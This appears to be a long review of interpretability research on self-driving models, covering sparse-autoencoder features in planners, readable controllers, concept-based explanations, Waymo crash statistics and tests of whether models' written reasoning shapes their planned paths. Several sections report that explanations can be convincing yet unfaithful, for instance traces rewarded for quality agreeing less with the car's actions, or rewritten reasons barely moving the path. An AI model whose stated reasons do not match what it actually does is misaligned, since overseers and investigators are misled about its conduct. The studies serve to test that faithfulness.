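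| Scene | Layer | Probe for a car ahead | Code (car, light, clear) | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | (3, 4) | 5 | (5, 0, 0) | 3.0 |
| Red light | (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Clear road | (−5, 0) | −3 | (0, 0, 5) | −3.0 |

The first number is positive for both the car and the light, so that number alone can't identify either. The probe, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, picks out the car, and the sparse autoencoder separates all three. Raising the car feature from 5 to 6 changes the layer's values to (3.6, 4.8) and the braking to 3.6.

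Suppose the later layers used weights of 0.36 and 0.48 instead. Braking for the car would still be 3.0, but braking for the red light would be zero. The light feature would still respond and a probe would still find the light, but the self-driving car would drive through the junction. Similarly, Alpamayo-1.5 detected obstacles but often planned paths into them. Researchers therefore have to test both what a feature responds to, which depends on the earlier layers, and how the later layers use it.

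### Route, speed and traffic lights in a small planner

Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on their planner's central vector, taken just before the planner generates its paths. The autoencoder had 384 features, of which 24 could be active at once. The vector also has 384 numbers, whereas sparse autoencoders usually have more features than their input has numbers, which helps separate quantities that are mixed together in the input.

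Next they grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which gave four main groups of 27 to 64 features each. One group was most active when the car was driving straight slowly or standing still, one when it was driving straight fast, and the other two in slow left and right turns. They then assigned each group to a route command (straight, left or right) and each scene to its most active group. The group's command matched the actual command, which they call route intent, in 98.3% of scenes.

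The groups reflect real structure, since nobody used the commands or speeds to form them, and a different grouping method put 94.3% of the features in the same groups. But the vector starts out as a combination of the route command and the car's past motion. Finding this information in the final vector shows that the planner kept it, which is less impressive than working it out from the image. The overall accuracy also depends on how common straight driving is. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight scenes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. This implies that roughly 80 to 90% of the scenes were straight, so guessing "straight" every time would have been about that accurate.

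They therefore measured how much the features depended on the image. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route commands and two invented histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. Then they divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
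| Command and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the others | 18.5% |

The first three rows don't involve the image, and they account for 67% of the variation in the vector that determines the planner's action. The exact shares depend on the test, which compared a stopped car with a moving one. Those histories are very different, and two more similar ones would have left a larger share for the image. The combinations are good evidence that the planner's use of the image depends on what the car is doing.

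To find features that responded to particular objects, they edited the images while keeping the command and history fixed. One model proposed a change that suited the scene, and another made the edit. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, turning the light red sharply changed a few features and changed the plan from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

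Some edits failed. One put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted several parked cars, and another added a clearly visible stop sign that barely changed the plan. The tests still show that the planner responds to lights and signs themselves, not only to the slowing that usually accompanies them, because the car's history was held fixed.

A single edit can also mislead if the planner's output varies by chance. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, erased objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and measured how far the path planned by Alpamayo 1 moved. Removing a red light moved it by an average of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 for a green one, which seems reasonable. But when they repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. In one scene the most influential object was a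 tennis racket. The test conditions were unusual for the model, which had only a single still image from one camera, with the other cameras blanked out.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

Gagvani and colleagues describe the effects of their interventions as predictable, and in one sense they are. Intervening on the most effective braking feature increased braking in all 64 scenes they tested, and stronger interventions nearly always produced more braking. The most effective feature for sideways movement was almost as consistent.

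However, such consistency doesn't show that a feature has a meaning. In the two-number example, pushing the layer in almost any direction changes the braking steadily, even if that direction represents nothing. A real planner is more complex, but it may respond similarly to small pushes. To show that the features are special, researchers would have to compare the effects of pushing along them with those of equally large pushes in random directions.

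Features would be more useful if what they respond to predicted what they do. For example, if a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, manually increasing its activation should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this for the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The correlation between a feature's response and its effect on braking was 0.172, which means that one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. The direction of the effect was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They call the alignment positive but moderate, but a correlation of 0.172 is weak.

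They also compared the effect of editing each feature with the driving behavior that usually accompanied it in unedited scenes. The correlation was 0.686 for sideways displacement and 0.434 for braking, but −0.289 for curvature, so features that normally accompanied sharper curves tended, if anything, to make the path straighter. The most effective braking feature belongs to the group most active in fast, straight driving. An engineer who named it after those scenes would probably not have guessed that it applied the brakes, although a fast car has more speed to lose.

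The weak link may have several causes. A red light changes many features at once, and the planner responds to their combined effect, so a feature that partly cancels another may have the "wrong" effect when changed alone. Gagvani and colleagues measured each feature's effects in the scenes where it was already most active, which did not necessarily contain lights or signs. Some of the edits were also faulty. An engineer therefore can't yet assume that raising a feature that responds to red lights will stop the car.

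A policy that fails when a feature is removed may simply be fragile. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) set selected features to zero while robot arms carried out tasks. Performance collapsed when the features were in the part of the network that produces movements, but this reflected broad sensitivity to the damage and did not show that the features controlled particular events.

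The features contain some useful information. When Gagvani and colleagues gave them to a small extra network that corrects the scores of candidate paths, the planner's average error fell by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% when the network received the original vector instead.

### "Car ahead" and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two larger planners, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths. They placed the sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where each path has its own vector. A feature can therefore have one value for a path that stops behind the car ahead and another for a path that hits it.

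In GTRS, several features responded to a car ahead, and they differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. GTRS received images from two moments side by side, and two of these features appeared to distinguish the car by time, with one linked to the car in the earlier image and the other to the car in the later one. Comparing the two could show how fast the car's image grows, but Motzkus and Bernhard did not test whether anything in the network makes that comparison.

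They did trace how the features affect the scores. GTRS predicts a separate score for each aspect of a path, such as progress or obeying traffic lights. After a quick estimate to find the most promising features, they replaced each one with its average value $\bar z_i$ and measured the change in each score $f_h$:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar z_i)}\big)\big|\,\right].$$

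The "car ahead" features influenced every score, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a car close in front often means a junction or light is nearby. A person might draw the same inference when a lorry hides the signal. But a car ahead doesn't make the light red, so a policy that relied on it might misjudge the light on an empty road or behind a driver who goes through a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard did not vary the light and the car separately, so it is unclear how often the correlation leads GTRS to choose the wrong path.

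For paths that would hit the car, the same features had a much stronger influence on the collision score and the time-to-collision score. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the network uses a human variable, because GTRS is trained to predict time to collision. Its designers supplied a score for whether each path keeps time to collision within a set limit, so training would have put something like it into the network whether or not it was useful for driving. The network also only has to predict whether a path meets the limit, which is a different task from tracking how many seconds remain.

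Removing the rear camera's image changed none of the iPad planner's features, and Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable influence of the camera on the output. They suspect that the same may be true of other models trained on NAVSIM, because the training data doesn't require a rear view. Human drivers learn to check their mirrors partly because other drivers honk at them, but a planner trained on recordings gets no such feedback. Cameras on every side are an advantage over human eyes only if the network learns to use them during training.

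### Better scores without three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then suppressed three features in GTRS that seemed to worsen several scores. They did not retrain the planner.

| Score (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Time to collision within the limit | 0.900 | 0.967 |
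| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became more cautious, making less progress but doing better on nearly every other measure. The starting score makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was, because inserting the sparse autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524. The final score is still higher than 0.524.

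Suppressing the three features improved the scores but reveals little about what they encode, because Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their effect on the scores and don't identify what they respond to. The overall score was also sensitive to small disturbances. It ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 depending on which of five sparse autoencoders of the same type was inserted, even though each reproduced at least 96% of the variation in the vectors. Repeating the test with several random sets of three features would show how much of the improvement was specific to these three.

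Motzkus and Bernhard also looked for features that track the car's own speed, acceleration and route command. The closest feature for each had a correlation of 0.85 on average. GTRS receives speed, acceleration and route command as inputs, as the smaller planner did.

### Roads, cars and lane clearance in world models

*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines three driving world models, networks that both predict how a scene will develop and plan the car's actions. In the paper's method, a feature is a block of up to four directions. Both its strength and its mix of directions can vary, which may suit objects, such as cars, that differ in several ways at once.

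One study compared the features with automatically generated labels for 300 street images. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best single feature for the road's outline scored 0.67 on average across the models and layers. The scores for cars, large vehicles and traffic lights averaged about 0.24. Linear probes on all the features together did better at recovering relations and states, averaging 0.72 on questions such as whether one car was ahead of another or in the same lane, and 0.73 on whether a light was red and whether a car was moving. Guessing would score 0.5 on most of these questions. Some tests were small, and the traffic-light result is based on 17 lights, five of them red.

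Tao and colleagues then searched for interventions that would prevent crashes in simulation. In one scene, a car driven by a model called SimWAM was about to hit a box truck. They took the block that best located cars and pushed it in a particular direction. This delayed the car's approach, and it avoided the truck in all three runs. In another scene, they removed a block associated with roads, and the car slowed down and took a different path past a delivery truck.

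The first intervention changed the layer by more than ten times the size of its original activity, and the second by two and a half times. Changes that large might help even if they were random, so Tao and colleagues tested random ones too. Three random directions within the car block all led to a crash, which suggests that the chosen direction mattered. But one of three random changes to the road block worked as well as removing it. The push to the car block also worked when they applied it only outside the part of the image that contained the truck, which is odd if the block's role is to represent the truck.

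The researchers chose both interventions through exploratory searches on the same scenes they used to demonstrate them. In DriveLaW, another of the models, the best interventions they found prevented contact in all three runs for six of eight crash scenes, but the car also passed every other driving check in only two of those scenes. Each run covered a single four-second plan, and the car could not use new observations to replan.

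They also measured lane clearance, the share of the car's own lane in the image that no vehicle covers, in 122 other, unaltered scenes. The car block was more active when clearance was low (correlation −0.69), and the road block was more active when it was high (correlation 0.64). A vehicle close in front covers more of the lane, so low clearance is related to the angular size of the vehicle ahead, one of the simpler cues that a driver might use instead of tau. After they adjusted for the recording and for how much of the image the lanes, roads and vehicles filled, the correlation for the car block shrank to −0.30, so much of the original link may have reflected how crowded the view was.

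### Has anyone looked for tau?

Researchers have found the car's own speed and route command encoded inside driving networks, but the networks had received both as inputs. They have also found the presence and position of other cars, the road's edges, the colour of traffic lights, and the car's offset and heading in its lane. Almost any system that drives would use all of these, as people do, so finding them is weak evidence of convergence on human strategies.

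*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested for something closer to anticipation by training linear probes to predict future positions from a driving model's raw input, early layers and late layers. The raw input served as a control, to separate what the network had worked out from what was obvious at the start. The models learned to play down clearly irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions they failed to emphasise the dangerous vehicle early enough. Interventions that made the internal predictions more accurate also led to safer plans, so the models were apparently using those predictions. However, a policy that plans from future positions may not need tau.

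*Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) comes closest to a search for tau, though the network it studied predicts collisions and doesn't drive. It used linear probes at different depths of the network to look for several kinds of motion, including the overall rate at which the view expands as the camera moves forward, and radial looming, which is the outward or inward motion left after allowing for that expansion. Both are rates of expansion rather than tau. The study kept all the clips from each video together when splitting the data, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the video.

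No published study appears to have probed a driving policy for tau or the direction of the tangent point. PilotNet, Gagvani and colleagues' planner and SimWAM could not have contained tau in its visual form, because they receive only one camera image at a time. Such a planner could still estimate the time to reach a stationary obstacle by dividing the distance to it by the car's speed. Gagvani and colleagues trained theirs to estimate distances as a side task.

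GTRS, with its two moments, and DriveLaW, which receives four frames covering about two seconds, would be better places to look. A successful probe would still be hard to interpret, because

$$\log \tau = \log Z - \log v.$$

If a layer linearly encodes the logarithms of distance and closing speed, a linear probe for $\log\tau$ will work even if the network never combines them. In ordinary traffic, where the cues are correlated, a probe might succeed even if the layer encodes less than that, so the scenes would have to separate the cues, as in the cue-conflict test.

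Researchers would then have to change the network's internal estimates of distance and closing speed. Halving both leaves their ratio, tau, unchanged, so a network that times its braking by tau should start to brake at the same moment. Halving only the distance estimate should make it brake sooner. The first result would be more informative, because a network that used distance alone would brake sooner in both cases.

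## Controllers built to be readable, and models that explain themselves

Engineers can design a driving policy to be readable instead of searching a finished network for the quantities it uses. They can restrict the part that makes the driving decisions, or train a large model to generate explanations of its driving in words. In both cases, the readable part explains the driving only if the driving depends on it.

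### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

The neural circuit policy, from 2020, is an extreme case of restriction. Grosu's *Neural circuit policies* describes a controller that turns 32 features of the camera image into a steering command using 19 neurons and 253 connections, few enough that an engineer could draw the whole circuit on one sheet of paper. Connecting every feature and every neuron to all 19 neurons would take 969 connections, so about three-quarters of the possible connections are missing.

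The neurons imitate the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. The usual equation for neurons of this type is

$$C\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = g\,(L - x_i) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(x_j)\,(E_{ij} - x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and $C$ sets how slowly it responds. The first term lets the voltage leak back to a resting level $L$ at a rate set by $g$. In the second term, each synapse pulls the voltage towards a level $E_{ij}$, which is high for excitatory synapses and low for inhibitory ones. The pull has strength $w_{ij}$ and grows as the sending neuron becomes more active, because $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

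The inputs also change how quickly the neuron reacts. Collecting the terms in $x_i$ gives a response time of $C/(g + \sum_j w_{ij}\sigma(x_j))$. If $C$ and $g$ are both 1 and the neuron has a single synapse of strength 3, it takes about a second to adjust when the sending neuron is quiet and a quarter of a second when it is fully active. A slow neuron smooths out flicker but also reacts late to real changes. With 30 images a second and a one-second response time, it reduces random noise in a feature to about an eighth.

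Grosu reports that the circuit generalised better and was more robust than black-box networks that were orders of magnitude larger, so the restriction apparently did not reduce performance. However, the 19 neurons are only part of the policy. The 32 features come from a much larger image network that was not designed to be readable.

The earlier *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) shows how such a circuit can be audited. The study took the circuit that makes a worm back away from a tap and trained it on small control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and parking. Plots of each neuron's activity showed two groups competing to control the pendulum, one keeping it from falling left and the other from falling right. Two of the neurons issued the commands, as they do in the worm.

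That explanation is useful, but it depends on inputs that already have a meaning, such as the pendulum's angle. In the steering circuit, an engineer might discover that one neuron turns the wheel left whenever feature 17 is high, but would then have to find out whether feature 17 responds to the tangent point, a row of parked cars or something else. The small circuit helps by reducing the search to 32 numbers, but interpreting them still takes the saliency maps and probes that researchers use on ordinary networks.

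### Policies written as decision trees

A decision tree is easier to read than a circuit of neurons. Wang, Xiao and colleagues fitted trees to neurons to describe what the neurons did, but a tree can also control the car directly. Each path through the tree then ends in a driving command or a short formula for computing one.

Decision trees are hard to train by the usual methods. Suppose one question in the tree is whether the gap ahead is under 20 metres. Moving the threshold to 20.1 metres changes the answer for almost none of the training examples, so the optimisation procedure has no signal for which way to adjust it. A common remedy is to let the answer change gradually from no to yes during training and make it sharp afterwards, but the sharpened tree may drive differently from the one that was trained. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies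 for Autonomous Driving*, developed a procedure that optimises the tree directly in its sparse, readable form.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a later paper on the method, reports that Paleja and colleagues tested their trees on six control tasks, four of which involved driving. In the driving tasks, the trees matched the alternatives or outperformed them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. Paleja and colleagues also ran the policies on 14 physical robot cars. The paper adds that engineers can verify such trees mathematically. They could, for instance, check every route through the tree for one that accelerates when the gap is very short.

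A tree could also show directly whether a policy uses time to contact. The question "is time to contact under four seconds?" is the same as asking whether

$$Z - 4v < 0,$$

where $Z$ is the distance and $v$ the closing speed. If the tree can ask about weighted sums of its inputs, an engineer could read the four seconds straight off the weights. A rule based on the deceleration needed to stop, $v^2/2Z$, contains a square and would not fit into a single question of this form. The restriction might therefore push a policy towards time to contact whether or not the task does, and finding it in such a tree would be weaker evidence of convergence than it looks.

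The tree would also have to receive distance and closing speed as inputs. A tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would be no more readable than a network, so on a car with cameras another component has to extract those quantities from the images first.

### Driving quantities for a simple controller

Direct perception splits driving between a network and a controller. In *DeepDriving*, the network estimates 13 quantities from an image, including the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and other cars. A short hand-written controller then calculates the steering and speed from these estimates. If the car brakes too late, an engineer can compare the estimated distance with the true one to see whether the network or the controller is at fault.

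A controller that relies on a short list of quantities can't use anything missing from the list. It would treat a cyclist who looks back over a shoulder the same as one at the same distance who doesn't, whereas an end-to-end model could in principle learn to respond to the glance. The designers also choose the perceptual variables in advance. *DeepDriving* borrowed Gibson's idea that perception should pick up what matters for action, but its quantities are mostly distances in metres, which people judge badly.

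Zheng and colleagues supplied human quantities instead, namely the directions of the near and far points in the two-point steering model. They expected a model of human steering to make the car's motion more natural and easier to interpret, and believed that they were the first to steer a real vehicle with one. Their one-fifth-scale car used two networks:

- One turned the camera image into an overhead map in which the cost was lowest along the centre of the lane and rose with the square of the distance from it. The controller could take both of its points from the centre line, or use the inside edge of a bend as the far point.
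- The other found a vehicle ahead, which could also serve as the far point.

The first network needed little human effort to train. Zheng and colleagues drove the car round the track for 30 minutes and used its satellite positioning and motion sensors to label about 80,000 images automatically. The network's output matched the correct maps with an average score of 0.97 out of 1. That average includes pixels far from the track, so it is a poor measure of how precisely the network located the centre line. The second network began as a standard object detector that found only 30% of the small cars. After further training on 7,000 images of them, it found 97%.

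Their version of the steering model also imitated the delays in a driver's thinking and arm movements. Those delays make the steering more human-like, but a computer doesn't need them, and a delay in a steering loop generally makes a car harder to keep stable. Human-like steering can therefore reduce performance even when the controller is completely transparent.

If a car steers well by the near and far points, the variables humans use are sufficient for the task, but a network that isn't built to use them might not learn them.

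### Concepts inside a working planner

Motional, a self-driving company, and researchers at MIT took an existing planner and rebuilt only its last step. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, call the result the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The original planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. It received a list of surrounding objects from a separate perception system, considered 146 candidate paths and scored each one for how closely it resembled human driving. Kenny and colleagues replaced the scoring layer with two new layers:

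1. The first rates every path on eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to another vehicle", which means within 3 metres.
2. The second calculates the path's score from those ratings and nothing else.

The first layer was trained on labelled scenes, and the second was trained to pick the same paths as the original planner. The rest of the network was left unchanged. On a large driving benchmark, the new planner's results were within 1% of the original's.

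The explanations shown to the driver are the ratings of the chosen path, so in this design they are part of the computation. Tomov (2026) says without qualification in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the explanations are "directly determining driving behavior". But Kenny and colleagues, who include Tomov, also built a version in which the concept layer runs beside the original scoring layer and does not influence the decision. Those explanations are added afterwards, and the team used this version in one of the three incidents they describe from a private test track.

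In that incident, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The safety driver blamed the zone, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked cars, it set off again. The displayed explanation was probably right, although moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone.

The other two incidents involved the version whose concepts determine the decision. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before it did, although there was no vehicle in front. The car still stopped there after the team removed the cone, so the planner had evidently mistaken something else for a stopped vehicle.

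The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, yet the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The safety driver noticed the low rating and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had stopped the car. Anyone judging only by the car's behaviour would have concluded that the planner recognised cyclists.

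The ratings were often wrong. On average across the concepts, the first layer detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. It did well on "slow" and failed almost completely on cyclists. Kenny and colleagues argue that it is often useful to know which concepts are poorly detected, because they reveal something the planner can't distinguish, and the cyclist example supports their argument.

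It is harder to explain how the planner drove so well using such poor ratings. This is probably because the second layer receives a number for each concept rather than a yes or no. If one path rates 2.1 for "close to another vehicle" and another rates 2.3, the difference can carry information unrelated to closeness, and training reinforces such differences whenever they help the planner pick the right path. The labels described types of scene, and if all 146 paths in a scene shared the same labels, a first layer that reproduced them perfectly would rate every path identically, leaving the second layer no basis for choosing between them.

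MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* quotes Kenny saying that the design "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The design guarantees that the ratings determine the choice of path, but not that each rating means what its name suggests. Engineers could test whether a rating matches its name by forcing the one for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and seeing whether the car drives on.

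### How Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason and a path

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both words and a planned path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a prominent example for driving, and the model that Cercola and colleagues tested, Alpamayo-1.5, is its successor. Alpamayo-R1 works in four steps:

1. It converts images from the car's cameras, and the car's own motion over the last two seconds, into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
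2. The language model writes a short explanation, known as a reasoning trace. One trace describes nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A smaller network starts from a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures and refines it in a few steps.
4. A simple motion model turns the finished sequence into a path about six seconds long.

If $a_t$ is the sequence partway through the third step, $o$ the images and past motion, and $r$ the reasoning trace, each refinement is

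$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r),$$

where $v$ is the smaller network's output and $\delta$ the step size. The trace comes first and $v$ receives it, but $v$ also receives everything that the language model extracted from the images. Nothing in the design stops $v$ from ignoring $r$. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) writes such a policy as a product,

$$\pi(a, r \mid o) = \pi(a \mid r, o)\,\pi(r \mid o).$$

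If the path doesn't depend on the trace, the first factor is just $\pi(a \mid o)$, and the model can still produce a sensible explanation and a sensible path.

The training traces came from labelling 700,000 video segments. Labellers first noted what might influence the car, using only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision. From fixed lists, they then chose at most one decision about speed, such as yielding, and at most one about direction, such as changing lanes, and wrote a trace that linked the decision to its causes. If the car was in a queue, they were supposed to give the stopped car ahead as the cause, not the red light beyond it. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

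These rules keep the labels specific and prevent them from citing events that hadn't happened yet. But the labellers decided which possible causes mattered after seeing what the car did next, and nobody had recorded the driver's actual reasons. A model trained on these labels learns to give the explanation an informed observer would give. The explanations also don't include perceptual variables such as tau. The closest item on the lists is keeping "a safe time gap" to the vehicle ahead, but a time gap depends on the car's own speed, whereas tau depends on the closing speed.

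After this imitation stage, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to make the trace match the path. A large AI model graded each trace from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. Rules converted the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the intention stated in the trace. The consistency reward was 1 if the actions and intention matched in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. Another reward scored the path's safety, smoothness and closeness to the human driver's path.

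| Training | Trace grade (0–5) | Consistency of trace and path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good traces | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows why it is risky to judge a model by its explanations. When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the traces, the traces became much more convincing but agreed less often with what the car was about to do. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* also found a tension between reasoning quality and driving performance after applying reinforcement learning to a leading driving model.

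The trace and the path could agree because the model derives both from the same images, so even a consistency of 1 would not show that the trace influences the path. Similarly, a passenger who says "we're slowing for the lights" every time the driver brakes has no effect on the car.

Training on traces improved the driving. On difficult recordings, the average error of the best of six proposed paths was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 for a model trained only on paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error. These gains could come from what the model learned about scenes during training, even if it doesn't use the trace while driving. Writing the trace also raises the delay before each plan from 29 to 99 milliseconds, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels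 1.4 metres in the extra time.

### Changing the reason

The direct test is to rewrite the reasoning trace, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They had to exclude another model, OmniDrive, because its path planner doesn't receive the reasoning.

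Any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, so they also paraphrased each trace without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. The table gives the remaining change in metres, averaged over the length of the path. The last row shows the effect of blanking the cameras, for comparison. ORION's figures come from a different dataset than the others.

| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
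|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Trace replaced with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated by a template | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to having its meaning changed, so what the text says apparently has little effect on them. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model to respond clearly to all three changes of meaning, but its path moved at most 19% as far as it did with blank cameras. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between text and path, since Alpamayo-1.5 had been through that stage and the version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had not.

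A fairer standard than blank cameras would be how far the path should move if the model followed the new text. If the text changes a nudge from left to right, a shift of one metre might be enough. If it changes "keep going" to "stop", the path should change far more. After 6.4 seconds, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 10 metres per second is 47 metres behind one that kept going, and the average difference over that time is about 18 metres. Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint moved by only 2.1 metres on average when the decision was wrong. Without separate figures for speed and direction, it is hard to say how much of the text the model followed.

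Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's trace had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can evidently plan nearly the same path without its explanation, although a false explanation can lead it off course. This partly reconciles the result with *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which masked different inputs and found that the trace had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's path. The two studies still disagree about altered reasoning, because *CausalDriveBench* also inserted it and saw no effect. Manalu and colleagues compared runs with the same scene and random seed, which makes small effects easier to detect and may explain some of the difference.

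*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5 drove on through a turn after writing an erroneous reasoning trace, but slowed down when the researchers substituted a correct one. But a robot-arm model in the same study barely changed its movements when they corrected its mistaken claim about what it was gripping, and Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning had almost no effect on its speed. The trace seems to have some influence in some situations, but not enough for a passenger or an accident investigator to rely on.

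Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited traces matched their paths. For every trace with a definite choice of left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Paths that ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
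| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test was probably unfair to them. Their traces often describe a nudge around an obstacle, and in one type of nudge, as Nvidia defines it, the car returns to its lane. Such a path may end in the centre of the lane, or on the side opposite the nudge if the road bends that way. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests many of them were full turns.

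AutoVLA's results also show that a model's paths can agree with its text without depending much on it. Its paths nearly always matched the direction described in its text, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on them. The model also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the text describing a left turn and the turn itself.

### Removing the cause

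A trace should also change when its stated cause is removed. Manalu and colleagues identified the object that each trace gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the camera images along with its shadows and reflections. Five people rated the editing method's quality at 4.6 out of 5. The researchers then had three of the models generate new traces and paths, erasing 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

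None of the new traces treated the missing object as present or relevant, so the traces depend on what is in the image and are not stock phrases. However, the paths did not always change when the traces did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

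This matches what Cercola and colleagues saw when they placed a car across the lane and Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it should stop but planned to drive as far as before. In both cases the written reasoning reflected the scene better than the driving did. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in language, calls faithfulness the central challenge and recommends testing it while the model is driving, since most of the evidence so far comes from single plans.

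The test also can't detect causes missing from a trace, because the researchers removed only objects named in it. If a model slows for a parked van but its traces always give the junction as the reason, erasing objects at the junction would show that the stated reason was false but wouldn't identify the van as the cause. To find the van, the researchers would have to erase objects not mentioned in the trace and check whether the path changed. They would also have to repeat this many times, because Panda and colleagues found that Alpamayo's most influential objects changed considerably from one random seed to the next.

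## Road records, passenger trust and official approval

Crash investigators have to work from what the car did and what the company tells them. They can't erase a truck from the scene and run the drive again, as researchers did with Alpamayo. One fleet, Waymo's, has also driven enough miles for statistical analysis.

### Crashes by type

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Companies have to report far smaller bumps than people do, so the researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept the 22% that a person would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos. Waymo's crash rate was 68%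 below the human rate overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), written by Waymo staff, describes the method. The table gives the number of crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, and the number Waymo would expect from average human drivers over the same distance.

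| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
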